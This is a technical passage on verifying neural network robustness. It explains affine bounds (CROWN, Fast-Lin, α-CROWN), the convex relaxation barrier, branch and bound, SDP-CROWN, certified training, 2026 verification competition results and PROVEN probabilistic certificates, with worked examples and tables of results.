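*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports how many neurons stay stable as the radius grows. The table below shows the results for its largest MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million parameters. One version was trained with TRADES, a common adversarial training method, and the other with a method that rewards neurons for keeping the same state on nearby inputs. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

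| l∞ radius | Stable neurons, TRADES | Verified, TRADES | Withstand attack, TRADES | Stable neurons, consistency training | Verified, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.4% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.3% | 96.1% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0% | 92.2% | 52.5% | 0% |

For the TRADES network, the share of verified images falls steeply between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, just as most neurons become unstable, but the attack success rate barely rises. An attack can miss misclassified points, so the true share of safe images may be below 96.1%. Even so, the fall in verified images probably reflects the verifier's limits much more than the network's behaviour. The verifier also searches by branch and bound, so an affine bound alone would certify no more images.

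The share of stable neurons is not enough to predict how many images the verifier can certify. At r = 0.3, consistency training keeps 52.5% of this network's neurons stable, but the verifier certifies none of its images. In a network with about 0.16 million parameters, slightly fewer neurons are stable (47.8%), yet the verifier certifies 60.1% of the images. A larger network with a similar share of stable neurons can have many more unstable neurons in total.

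The share of unstable neurons depends heavily on the training method and radius. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) puts it at about 1% for the networks and radii that researchers typically study. The TRADES network's share is already many times higher at r = 0.1.

### The slope at large radii

Once the perturbations are much larger than x₀ and the network's constants, those values hardly affect the bound. In a ReLU network without constants, multiplying the input x by ten multiplies every neuron's value by ten. The limits l and u scale in the same way, so the slopes of the lines approach fixed values, the slack grows in proportion to r, and the provable minimum falls almost linearly with r.

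The true minimum also approaches a straight line, but that line can be much flatter than the bound's. In the running example, the true minimum stays at 1, while CROWN's bound falls by 1 for each unit of radius and Fast-Lin's by about ½.

A random network shows how large the difference can become. Take n inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons and one output, with x₀ = 0 and no constants. Draw all weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Each hidden neuron's input then ranges from about −h to h, where h ≈ 0.8r√n, and Fast-Lin gives both of its lines slope ½. The bound has two parts:

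- The sloped parts of the lines combine into an affine function of x, in which weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Over the perturbation set, this lowers the bound by about 0.5h.
- The constants of the upper lines do not cancel. About half the neurons have a negative output weight, and each lowers the bound by h/2 times the size of that weight. Together they lower it by about 0.2√n·h.

For n = 1,024, the provable minimum is about −6.9h with the affine bound and −12.8h with interval propagation. The true minimum cannot be much below −2.5h, because a random matrix of this kind at most roughly doubles the Euclidean length of its input, ReLUs do not increase that length, and the output weights have length about 1. At large radii, the affine bound therefore still loses about half as much as interval propagation, and the ratio of its provable minimum to the true one grows at least in proportion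 to √n.

### Depth, width and weights

Mao and colleagues analyse how a network's shape affects the tightness of interval bounds, which they measure as the width of the exact output range divided by the width computed by interval propagation. For a network with two layers and no activation functions, the exact width depends on |W₂W₁| and the interval width on |W₂||W₁|. Positive and negative products can cancel only in the exact width. With random weights, tightness falls in proportion to 1/√n and is about 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. It also falls at least exponentially with depth, and with six layers of this width it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Experiments on randomly initialised ReLU networks follow the same pattern. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) also finds that interval bounds widen rapidly from layer to layer before training starts.

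Training can reverse this, but it lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at r = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2% after adversarial training, compared with 0.803 and 63.0% after training on interval bounds.

These figures do not apply directly to affine bounds. Mao and colleagues measure tightness at a vanishingly small radius, where no neuron is unstable and an affine bound would be exact. Width starts to loosen affine bounds only as neurons become unstable, as in the random network above.

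Tang shows that depth alone does not determine how tight affine bounds are. If all weights are non-negative and there are no constants, every neuron after the first layer receives a non-negative input and stays stable, so relaxing only those later layers adds no error. Relaxing the first layer as well introduces an error that passes through all the later ones. In Tang's example, each layer has d neurons and every weight equals 1/dᵖ, so each layer multiplies the error by d^(1−p). With d = 100, the error shrinks tenfold per layer for p = 1.5 and grows tenfold for p = 0.5.

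The change that Tang calls a phase transition affects only the absolute error. The later layers multiply the error and the network's true output by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. This rescaling does not change the sign of the bound, so the example does not show that deeper networks are harder to certify. The stronger reason to expect them to be harder is that they mix positive and negative weights, so true values can cancel while slack accumulates.

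Tang also shows that extending the affine relaxation back through more layers can make the final bound arbitrarily worse. Starting from intervals at a later layer avoids the negative values that a sloped lower line allows for a ReLU's output. Researchers had already seen CROWN do worse than plain intervals on networks trained with interval bounds. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traces this to badly chosen lines and proves that CROWN with suitable lines is at least as tight as intervals.

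### Smooth activation functions

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) extends stability to any activation function by calling a neuron stable if its relaxation is exact on the interval. Sigmoid and tanh neurons are then unstable at any radius above zero, because no straight line matches a curve exactly. Their slack starts small, however, because if the second derivative is about k on an interval of half-width h, the line between the endpoints misses the curve by at most about |k|h²/2.

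The same quadratic growth appears for a smooth margin as a whole. Let g be the margin's gradient at x₀, and suppose its second derivative in any direction is at most M in absolute value. By Taylor's theorem, the tangent at x₀ differs from the margin by at most Mr²/2 in an l2 ball of radius r. Lowering the tangent by this amount gives an affine lower bound with minimum

m(x₀) − r‖g‖₂ − Mr²/2.

The second term, the loss from the slope, grows in proportion to r. The third allows for curvature and grows with r². With ‖g‖₂ = 2 and M = 4, the slope term is 0.2 and the curvature term 0.02 at r = 0.1, but both are 2 at r = 1. The true minimum is at most m(x₀) − r‖g‖₂ + Mr²/2, so the relaxation gap of this bound is at most Mr². In an l∞ ball of radius r, points can be as far as r√d from x₀ in Euclidean distance, so the curvature term can be d times as large.

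This applies when the noise is small. Sigmoid outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so using horizontal lines at 0 and 1 as bounds limits each neuron's slack to 1, however large h becomes.

### What the affine shape costs

A worst-case certificate can be tight even when the affine function fits the margin poorly, as long as the function's minimum is close to the margin's minimum. Anderson and Sojoudi attribute the looseness to an affine function's poor fit over a large input set. The Taylor argument seems to support them, but it shows only that the fit gets worse.

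At every radius, some affine lower bound on the margin has zero relaxation gap. One example is the constant equal to the margin's true minimum over the perturbation set, which is an affine function with every coefficient of x equal to 0. Requiring the bound to be affine therefore does not by itself loosen the worst-case bound.

In the running example at r = 3, the constant 1 is a valid affine lower bound and certifies the decision. CROWN's bound, 0.5 + x/2, is also valid but falls to −1 at x = −3. Changing the first ReLU's lower slope raises the proven minimum to 0 at best, with a slope of ½. The entire gap between CROWN's bound and the constant comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, layer by layer. But the best constant bound is the true minimum, which is NP-hard to find in general.

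For probabilistic guarantees, the affine shape does make the bound looser. The best worst-case bound can be flat, but a tight bound on the probabilistic robustness level also has to follow the margin over the likely inputs. In the running example at r = 1.1, with uniform noise and ε = 0.1, the true level is 1.12. The best affine lower bound passes through the margin's graph at x = −1 and x = 1.1, and gives a level of only 1.06.

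The cost can be far greater with many inputs. Consider the margin

m(x) = c − (|x₁| + … + |x_d|),

which a ReLU network can compute exactly because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let x₀ = 0 and let each coordinate vary independently and uniformly between −r and r. The worst inputs are the corners of the cube, where the margin is c − dr. For d = 3,072, random noise lowers the margin by 1,536r on average, with a standard deviation of 16r. With ε = 0.001, the probabilistic robustness level is about c − 1,585r, so the loss is only about 52% of the worst case.

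No affine lower bound can prove any of this improvement. Its value at each corner is at most c − 3,072r, and its value at the centre is the average of its corner values, so it is at most c − 3,072r there too. Because the noise is symmetric, the affine function is at or below its central value with probability at least ½. It therefore cannot prove a level above the worst case for any ε below ½. The constant c − 1,585r would give the right answer, but it exceeds the margin near the corners, so it is not a lower bound on the whole set.

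## Tightening the worst-case bound

An affine bound becomes loose mainly because the algorithm relaxes each ReLU separately. The running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), is safe at every radius, yet CROWN certifies it only up to r = 2 and Fast-Lin only up to about 2.41. A verifier can reduce or eliminate this looseness by choosing better lines, adding constraints that link neurons, or splitting the problem into cases, but each of these takes more computing time. Another option is to train the network so that few neurons need relaxing, but this lowers its accuracy.

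### Optimising the lower slopes

CROWN picks each lower slope by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN treats every slope α as a variable between 0 and 1 and searches for the values that give the highest provable lower bound on the margin. It computes the bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. The bound is valid at every step, so the search can stop at any time.

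In the running example with r above 1, only ReLU(x+1) needs a lower line, and the affine bound is

1 + α(x + 1) − (x + r)/2.

If α is above ½, the bound is lowest at x = −r, where it equals 1 − α(r − 1), so reducing α raises this minimum. If α is below ½, the bound is lowest at x = r, where it equals 1 + α(r + 1) − r, so increasing α raises it. The best slope is therefore ½, which makes the bound 1.5 − r/2 for every x. At r = 2 this is 0.5, compared with 0 for CROWN and 0.25 for Fast-Lin. The bound now certifies robustness for r below 3.

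In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the limits l and u of later neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises these limits together with the final bound. Tighter limits shrink the triangle around each ReLU, which a better lower line alone cannot do. However, every step of the search recomputes the bounds, which adds computation. In the *SDP-CROWN* experiments, α-CROWN took 4 to 47 seconds per image on six CIFAR-10 networks.

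### The convex relaxation barrier

α-CROWN uses a single lower line for each neuron, but a linear program can use the whole triangle. Write a and b for the outputs of ReLU(x+1) and ReLU(x). For r above 1, the program minimises 1 + a − b subject to

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x + 1, b ≤ (x + r)/2 and −r ≤ x ≤ r.

The solution is x = −1, a = 0 and b = (r − 1)/2, which again gives 1.5 − r/2. At x = −1 the real ReLU(x) outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to (r − 1)/2.

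No method that picks lines around these triangles can give a tighter bound than the linear program if both use the same l and u. The method's affine function lies below 1 + a − b at every point the triangles allow, including the program's solution, so its minimum cannot be higher than the program's. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They showed that it applies to all the fast propagation methods of the time and found in experiments that it can be severe, as Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues recount in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020).

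Tjandraatmadja's group also measured the barrier on their own networks. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images were certified and, where comparable, the average time per image. The two fully connected networks were trained in the ordinary way, the CIFAR-10 network was trained on adversarial examples, and the convolutional MNIST network was trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks easier to certify.

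| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100, r = 0.026 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200, r = 0.015 | MNIST, convolutional, r = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, convolutional, r = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
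| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| Withstand attack | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On the smaller of the ordinary networks, the linear program certifies only 24% of the images that withstand attack. On the DiffAI network it certifies 89%, even though the radius is more than ten times larger. Training therefore strongly affects how loose the triangle relaxation is.

FastC2V and OptC2V, both from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle's bounds depend only on a neuron's total input, not on the individual values that produce it. Consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line is (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it allows an output of 1, but the true output is 0. The upper bounds x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1 are also valid, and the second equals 0 at this point. The triangle's line is the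 average of the two. With n such inputs, half at 1 and half at −1, the triangle overestimates the output by n/2.

A neuron with 20 inputs can need up to about 1.8 million of these inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by using an algorithm that finds the inequality a given point violates most. Its running time is proportional to the number of inputs. FastC2V computes an ordinary affine bound, reconstructs the point where that bound is lowest, replaces the upper line of any neuron where that point violates a new inequality, and computes the bound again. It certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks tested. OptC2V adds the inequalities to the linear program, which is slower but certifies more images.

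Neither method helps with the running example. Each of its ReLUs has only one input, so the triangle is already the tightest relaxation of a single neuron.

### Constraints that link neurons

The running example needs a constraint that relates the two neurons. Since x + 1 is always greater than x, ReLU(x+1) is never below ReLU(x), so a ≥ b. Adding this inequality to the linear program gives 1 + a − b ≥ 1, and 1 is the true minimum at every radius of 1 or more.

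Finding useful constraints is harder in a large network. A network with 65,000 neurons has about two billion pairs, and many more groups of three or four. kPoly jointly relaxes small groups of neurons in the same layer. In the table above, it certifies far more images than the triangle program on the ordinary networks, taking between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image on average.

Another option is to add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN incorporates them into the affine bound. For example, b − a ≤ 0 holds for every input, so for any γ ≥ 0

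1 + a − b + γ(b − a)

never exceeds the margin. With γ = 1 the two outputs cancel before the algorithm relaxes them, leaving exactly 1. The verifier can optimise these multipliers together with the slopes. GCP-CROWN gets its cutting planes from a mixed-integer programming solver, and a later method, BICCOS, also derives them from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out.

The proven barrier applies to the triangle relaxation, not to convex relaxations in general. For a network with one hidden layer, relaxing all the ReLUs jointly gives the exact minimum, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. But that hull is hard to compute. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem.

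*SDP-CROWN* argues that, because verification is NP-hard, every method based on convex relaxation must become loose at large enough perturbations. NP-hardness implies only that, unless P = NP, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time is exact for all networks. A particular network can still have a tight relaxation at every radius, as the running example does.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and treats its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If both cases have a positive lower bound on the margin, the decision is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron in each case that failed. Splitting every unstable neuron gives the exact answer, but the number of cases can double with each neuron.

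In the running example, splitting ReLU(x) at zero is enough to recover the true minimum margin of 1 at every radius above 1. For x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 2. For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0, and a lower line of slope 0 for ReLU(x+1) gives a minimum of 1. The verifier must choose the slope again after splitting. At r = 2, CROWN's rule would pick slope 1 in the case x ≤ 0 and prove a minimum of only 0.

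In a deeper network, a condition such as z ≤ 0 on a hidden neuron cuts the perturbation set along a complicated boundary, so the simple formula for the minimum no longer applies. β-CROWN handles this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever z ≤ 0, m + βz is at most the margin m, so a lower bound on m + βz over the whole perturbation set is also a lower bound on the margin in this case. The verifier can therefore keep using the simple formula and optimise β along with the slopes. This avoids solving a separate linear program for each case and lets a graphics processor handle many cases at once.

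How much a split helps also depends on which neuron is split. Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(x+1) at x = −1 and keeps the old limits −r and r for ReLU(x). Both cases still give 1.5 − r/2, even with the best β, so the split doesn't improve the bound. Recomputing the limits of ReLU(x) in each case recovers the true minimum of 1, but doing this throughout a large network adds computation to every case.

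A verifier can also split the perturbation set directly. Deng and colleagues do this for attackers who can change up to k pixels. Each case has a set of pixels S and a level j, and allows at most k − j changed pixels outside S. With k = 4 and j = 2, for example, the affine bound only has to cover two changes outside S, instead of the four most harmful changes anywhere in the image. If a case fails, the algorithm either replaces S with several smaller sets or adds a pixel to S and raises j by one. With k = 5, the algorithm certified 87.2% of candidate instances on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool. Its average times were 75 and 151 seconds.

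### Semidefinite bounds for l2 balls

Setting separate limits for each neuron amounts to replacing the l2 ball with the cube that encloses it, which causes the loss of up to a factor of √n described in the previous section.

Semidefinite programming avoids this by tracking products of neuron values, so it can express a limit on the sum of their squares. But it needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, and its running time grows roughly as n³. SDP-CROWN uses the same idea to improve only the constant in an affine bound.

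Suppose the inputs z to n ReLUs lie in a ball of radius ρ around 0, and we want a bound

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h.

Increasing z_i from 0 changes the difference c·ReLU(z) − g·z by c_i − g_i per unit, and decreasing it changes the difference by g_i per unit. The worst change per unit is therefore φ_i = min(c_i − g_i, g_i, 0). The minimum difference over the ball is −ρ‖φ‖₂, so this is the best possible h. With the usual lines, the standard method gives −ρ‖φ‖₁ instead, which accounts for the factor of √n.

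If the ball has a different centre v, the method introduces a multiplier λ > 0 for the constraint ‖z − v‖₂ ≤ ρ. The minimum then splits into a separate problem for each neuron, and the constant becomes

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖v‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ),

where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λv_i, g_i + λv_i, 0). Any λ > 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimise this one extra number per layer together with the slopes.

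*SDP-CROWN* tests the method on 200 images per network. The table shows the share of images certified and the average time. The Lipschitz bound in the last column is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation.

| Network and l2 radius | Withstand attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 29% |
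| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (201 s) | 20% (210 s) | 49% (12 s) | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 6% (286 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 47.5% |

On the small MNIST network, branching and cutting planes certify more images than SDP-CROWN but take much longer. A full semidefinite program certifies still more, 53%, in about 18 minutes per image. On ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, a full semidefinite program is impractical, and branching adds only 2.5 percentage points to α-CROWN's result. Even the crude Lipschitz bound certifies far more images. The experimenters had retrained all these networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which favours the Lipschitz method, so the ranking may differ on ordinary networks.

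### Training networks that are easy to certify

Interval training makes the bound part of the training objective. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, the network minimises

κL(scores) + (1 − κ)L(−margin bounds),

where L is the usual classification loss and κ sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and certified margins.

Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in an ordinarily trained network, while most neurons in a network trained with interval bounds were inactive throughout the perturbation set. Inactive neurons block perturbations, but they also block information about the image and receive no gradient during training, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy.

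Lyu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a function that is nearly flat for low inputs, rises, and flattens again above an adjustable threshold. A neuron can then be insensitive to perturbations while still giving a positive output. On CIFAR-10 at r = 2/255, one version reduced the error on clean images from 39.2% to 34.2% and the interval-verified error from 55.2% to 47.8%. At r = 8/255, the verified error fell from 70.8% to 67.3%.

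Their experiments also show how badly CROWN's default lines can fail on networks trained this way. On a CIFAR-10 network at r = 8/255, plain interval bounds gave a verified error of 70.1%. Using CROWN's rule for just the last layer raised this to 85.7%. A cheaper variant of CROWN that carries affine bounds forwards through the network certified no images, with an average margin bound of about −246,000. Full CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory, so they did not test it on this network.

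The cause is the sloped lower line, which can go below 0. With a slope of 0 instead, the two variants gave verified errors of 70.01% and 70.05%, slightly better than intervals did. α-CROWN can also choose slope 0, so a good search should avoid the problem.

More recent networks are trained with both interval bounds and adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for six of them, using l∞ perturbations and α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

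| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

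At 8/255, better verification could raise the standard network's certified accuracy to 36.8% at most. The relaxation gap is therefore no longer the main obstacle for this network, which already misclassifies 43% of clean images. The verifier still matters at 2/255, where the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but may be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be between 60.3% and 74.6%.

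### Results from the 2026 verification competition

The regular track of the competition had 3,373 instances, and solving one meant either proving that a property holds or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. It combines slope optimisation, linear constraints and branch and bound, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT followed with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

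SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much the more computationally demanding techniques add. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits into cases. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It proved almost as many properties as α,β-CROWN on a malware classification benchmark (120 versus 121), but far fewer on the aircraft collision avoidance networks (54 versus 139). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks left out images that CROWN could already certify.

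Neither the number of parameters nor the radius is enough to predict whether a verifier will succeed. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on the image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those instances perturb only a single pixel. For a fixed network, a larger radius makes certification harder, as with the TRADES network in the previous section. But verification times out less often on the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255, probably because training for a larger radius leaves fewer unstable neurons. Widening the networks more than doubles the share of timeouts at 2/255 but makes no difference at 8/255.

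One benchmark targets unstable neurons by including networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, and SuperSimple solved 52. These totals include both the original and the rewritten networks, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra unstable neurons.

One of the hardest benchmarks used the six networks in the certified training table. It had 60 instances, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, found 11 counterexamples and left 22 instances unsolved. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

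Some reported proofs may be wrong. On the Transformer benchmark for CIFAR-10 with r = 1/255, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The Transformer benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed.

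## Combining an affine bound with a known noise distribution

The techniques in the previous section tighten the worst-case bound. PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, instead takes an affine bound from Fast-Lin, CROWN or a similar method and calculates how often random noise leaves that bound positive. The calculation adds little computing time, but the certificate keeps most of the affine bound's looseness.

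### From an affine function to a probability

Let L(x) = a·x + d be an affine lower bound on the margin m, and let X be a random input that always stays inside the perturbation set. Wherever L is positive, m is positive too, so

P(m(X) > 0) ≥ P(L(X) > 0).

This proof assumes nothing about the network beyond the affine bound. Similarly, an affine upper bound U gives P(m(X) > 0) ≤ P(U(X) > 0), which can prove that a network fails a probabilistic guarantee.

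The distribution of a network's output is hard to compute, but L(X) is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. If the coordinates are independent, convolving the densities of the weighted coordinates gives the exact distribution of the sum. Weng and colleagues suggest this when the input has few coordinates and use a simpler inequality for images.

PROVEN calls the resulting probability the "confidence" of the certificate. It corresponds to 1 − ε, the share of noisy inputs that keep their label, not to 1 − δ. PROVEN draws no samples, so an unlucky sample cannot make the certificate false.

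### Independent bounded noise

Suppose each coordinate of the noise is independent, has mean zero and lies between −r and r. The sum a·(X − x₀) then consists of independent terms, each between −r|aᵢ| and r|aᵢ|. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a sum strays far from its mean:

P(a·(X − x₀) ≤ −s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2r²‖a‖₂²)).

Setting the right-hand side to ε and solving for s gives the certificate. The margin is positive with probability at least 1 − ε if

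a·x₀ + d ≥ r‖a‖₂·√(2 ln(1/ε)).

The worst-case certificate also uses the value of the affine bound at the original input, but requires it to exceed r‖a‖₁, so PROVEN gains by changing this threshold. At ε = 0.0001, the square root in PROVEN's threshold is 4.29. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and weights of equal size, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, so the threshold shrinks by a factor of 28/4.29 ≈ 6.5.

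The table gives the deductions for this case in units of r‖a‖₂. The last column uses a normal approximation for uniform noise, which is accurate for this many pixels but is not a proven bound.

| Tolerated error ε | Worst case | Hoeffding | Uniform noise, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 3.03 | 1.34 |
| 0.0001 | 28 | 4.29 | 2.15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 | 5.26 | 2.74 |

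The deduction grows only with the square root of log(1/ε), so requiring a smaller error rate ε increases it slowly. For a digit classifier, covering all nine rival classes by allowing each an error rate of ε/9 raises the deduction at ε = 0.0001 from 4.29 to 4.78.

With few inputs, the Hoeffding certificate can be weaker than the worst-case one. The ratio of ‖a‖₁ to ‖a‖₂ is at most the square root of the number of inputs, so at ε = 0.0001 there is no gain with 18 inputs or fewer. The gain also depends on bounding the noise in the l∞ norm. For noise in an l2 ball, the worst case subtracts only r‖a‖₂, which is less than the Hoeffding deduction for any ε below 0.6. Weng and colleagues say that inequalities between norms easily extend their analysis to l1 and l2, but those inequalities alone do not produce a gain for either norm.

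Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the noise, so its bound must hold even for the most spread-out distribution on that range, coin-flip noise, which moves every pixel up or down by the full r. Uniform noise has a third of that variance. Weng and colleagues attacked a two-layer convolutional MNIST network with random noise at r = 0.25, using at most 300,000 samples. The attack succeeded on 25% of 100 test images with uniform noise and on 72% with coin-flip noise. These percentages are not the probability that a single noisy image is misclassified.

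Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance into account. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses it to bound how far a compressed network's output strays from the original's. In the paper's one-input example, the proven probability rises from 0.139 with Hoeffding to 0.236 with Bernstein. Calculating the probability exactly from the same affine bounds, which is easy with one input, gives 0.78. For 784 equal weights and uniform noise, the usual form of Bernstein's inequality for sums would cut the deduction at ε = 0.0001 from 4.29 to about 2.6. That form depends on the largest single term in the sum. *SimCert* instead uses the largest deviation of the whole sum, which would make the bound much weaker than Hoeffding's in this case.

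Weng and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric and leave asymmetric noise to future work, but Hoeffding's inequality requires only a mean of zero. They also remark that the result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric, but symmetry isn't enough. Suppose a single coin flip determines whether all pixels move by r in the direction that lowers the affine bound or all move by r in the opposite direction. The weighted sum is symmetric, but it takes its worst-case value half the time.

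### The running example

For m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), CROWN's bound is 2 + x/2 − r/2, which is positive when x > r − 4. If x is uniform between −r and r, the bound is positive with probability 2/r for r ≥ 2, while m(x) itself is positive with probability 1 at every radius. The table compares the 2/r result with the exact probabilities from two other affine bounds and with Hoeffding's inequality applied to CROWN's bound.

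| Radius r | CROWN | Fast-Lin | Slope ½, best for the worst case | CROWN with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 2, the worst-case formula already proves a probability of 1, while Hoeffding's inequality proves only 0.39 from the same line.

The affine bound with the highest minimum can certify the lowest probability. With a lower slope of ½, the bound is flat, and at r = 4 it equals −0.5 everywhere, so it certifies a probability of 0. CROWN's line has a lower minimum there, −2, but it is positive for half the inputs.

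Even so, a probability of 0.5 is rarely useful. If we tolerate an error rate of 0.1, CROWN's line works up to r = 2.22, which is 11% more than its worst-case radius of 2. The flat line works for every r below 3. The best slope therefore depends on both the radius and the error rate, but neither CROWN's rule nor worst-case optimisation uses the error rate.

### Slack at the original input

PROVEN subtracts a different amount than the worst-case method does, but from the same centre value, a·x₀ + d. This value equals the true margin at x₀ minus the error the relaxation introduces at that point. The error depends on the pre-activation bounds, which must hold over the whole perturbation set, including corners that random noise almost never reaches. It therefore grows with r, just as in the worst-case method.

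Once the centre value is negative, Hoeffding's inequality gives no certificate at any error rate. An exact calculation does little better, because under symmetric noise the affine function then has at most a 50% chance of being positive. No useful certificate can therefore extend beyond the radius at which the centre value reaches zero, which is r = 4 for CROWN's bound in the running example.

The cap can be close to the worst-case radius. In the random network with 1,024 hidden neurons from the section on looseness, the total loss is 6.9h, where h is the largest change in a hidden neuron's input. Only about 0.5h of that comes from the slope, so reducing the slope's deduction to zero would still leave a loss of about 6.4h.

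### Radii on trained networks

Weng and colleagues searched for the largest radius that PROVEN can certify at each of several error rates. The table shows their results for ReLU networks with CROWN's bounds and independent bounded noise. Each radius is an average over ten test images. A name such as 4×[1024] means four layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% of noise | 5% of noise | Gain at 99.99% |
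|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[20] | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76.1% |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 47.1% |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

The gain falls from 78.9% to 10.6% as the networks get deeper. Averages over 100 images give a similar gain of 10.7% for the seven-layer network, so the small sample is not the reason for the drop.

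Weng and colleagues suggest two causes: affine bounds become looser with depth, and the variance increases. The 5% column is evidence for the first. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% shrinks Hoeffding's deduction from 4.29 to 0.32 times r‖a‖₂, so the 5% radius is nearly at the cap. If variance were the main obstacle, this change would increase the radius considerably, but it adds only 0.5% on the four-layer MNIST network.

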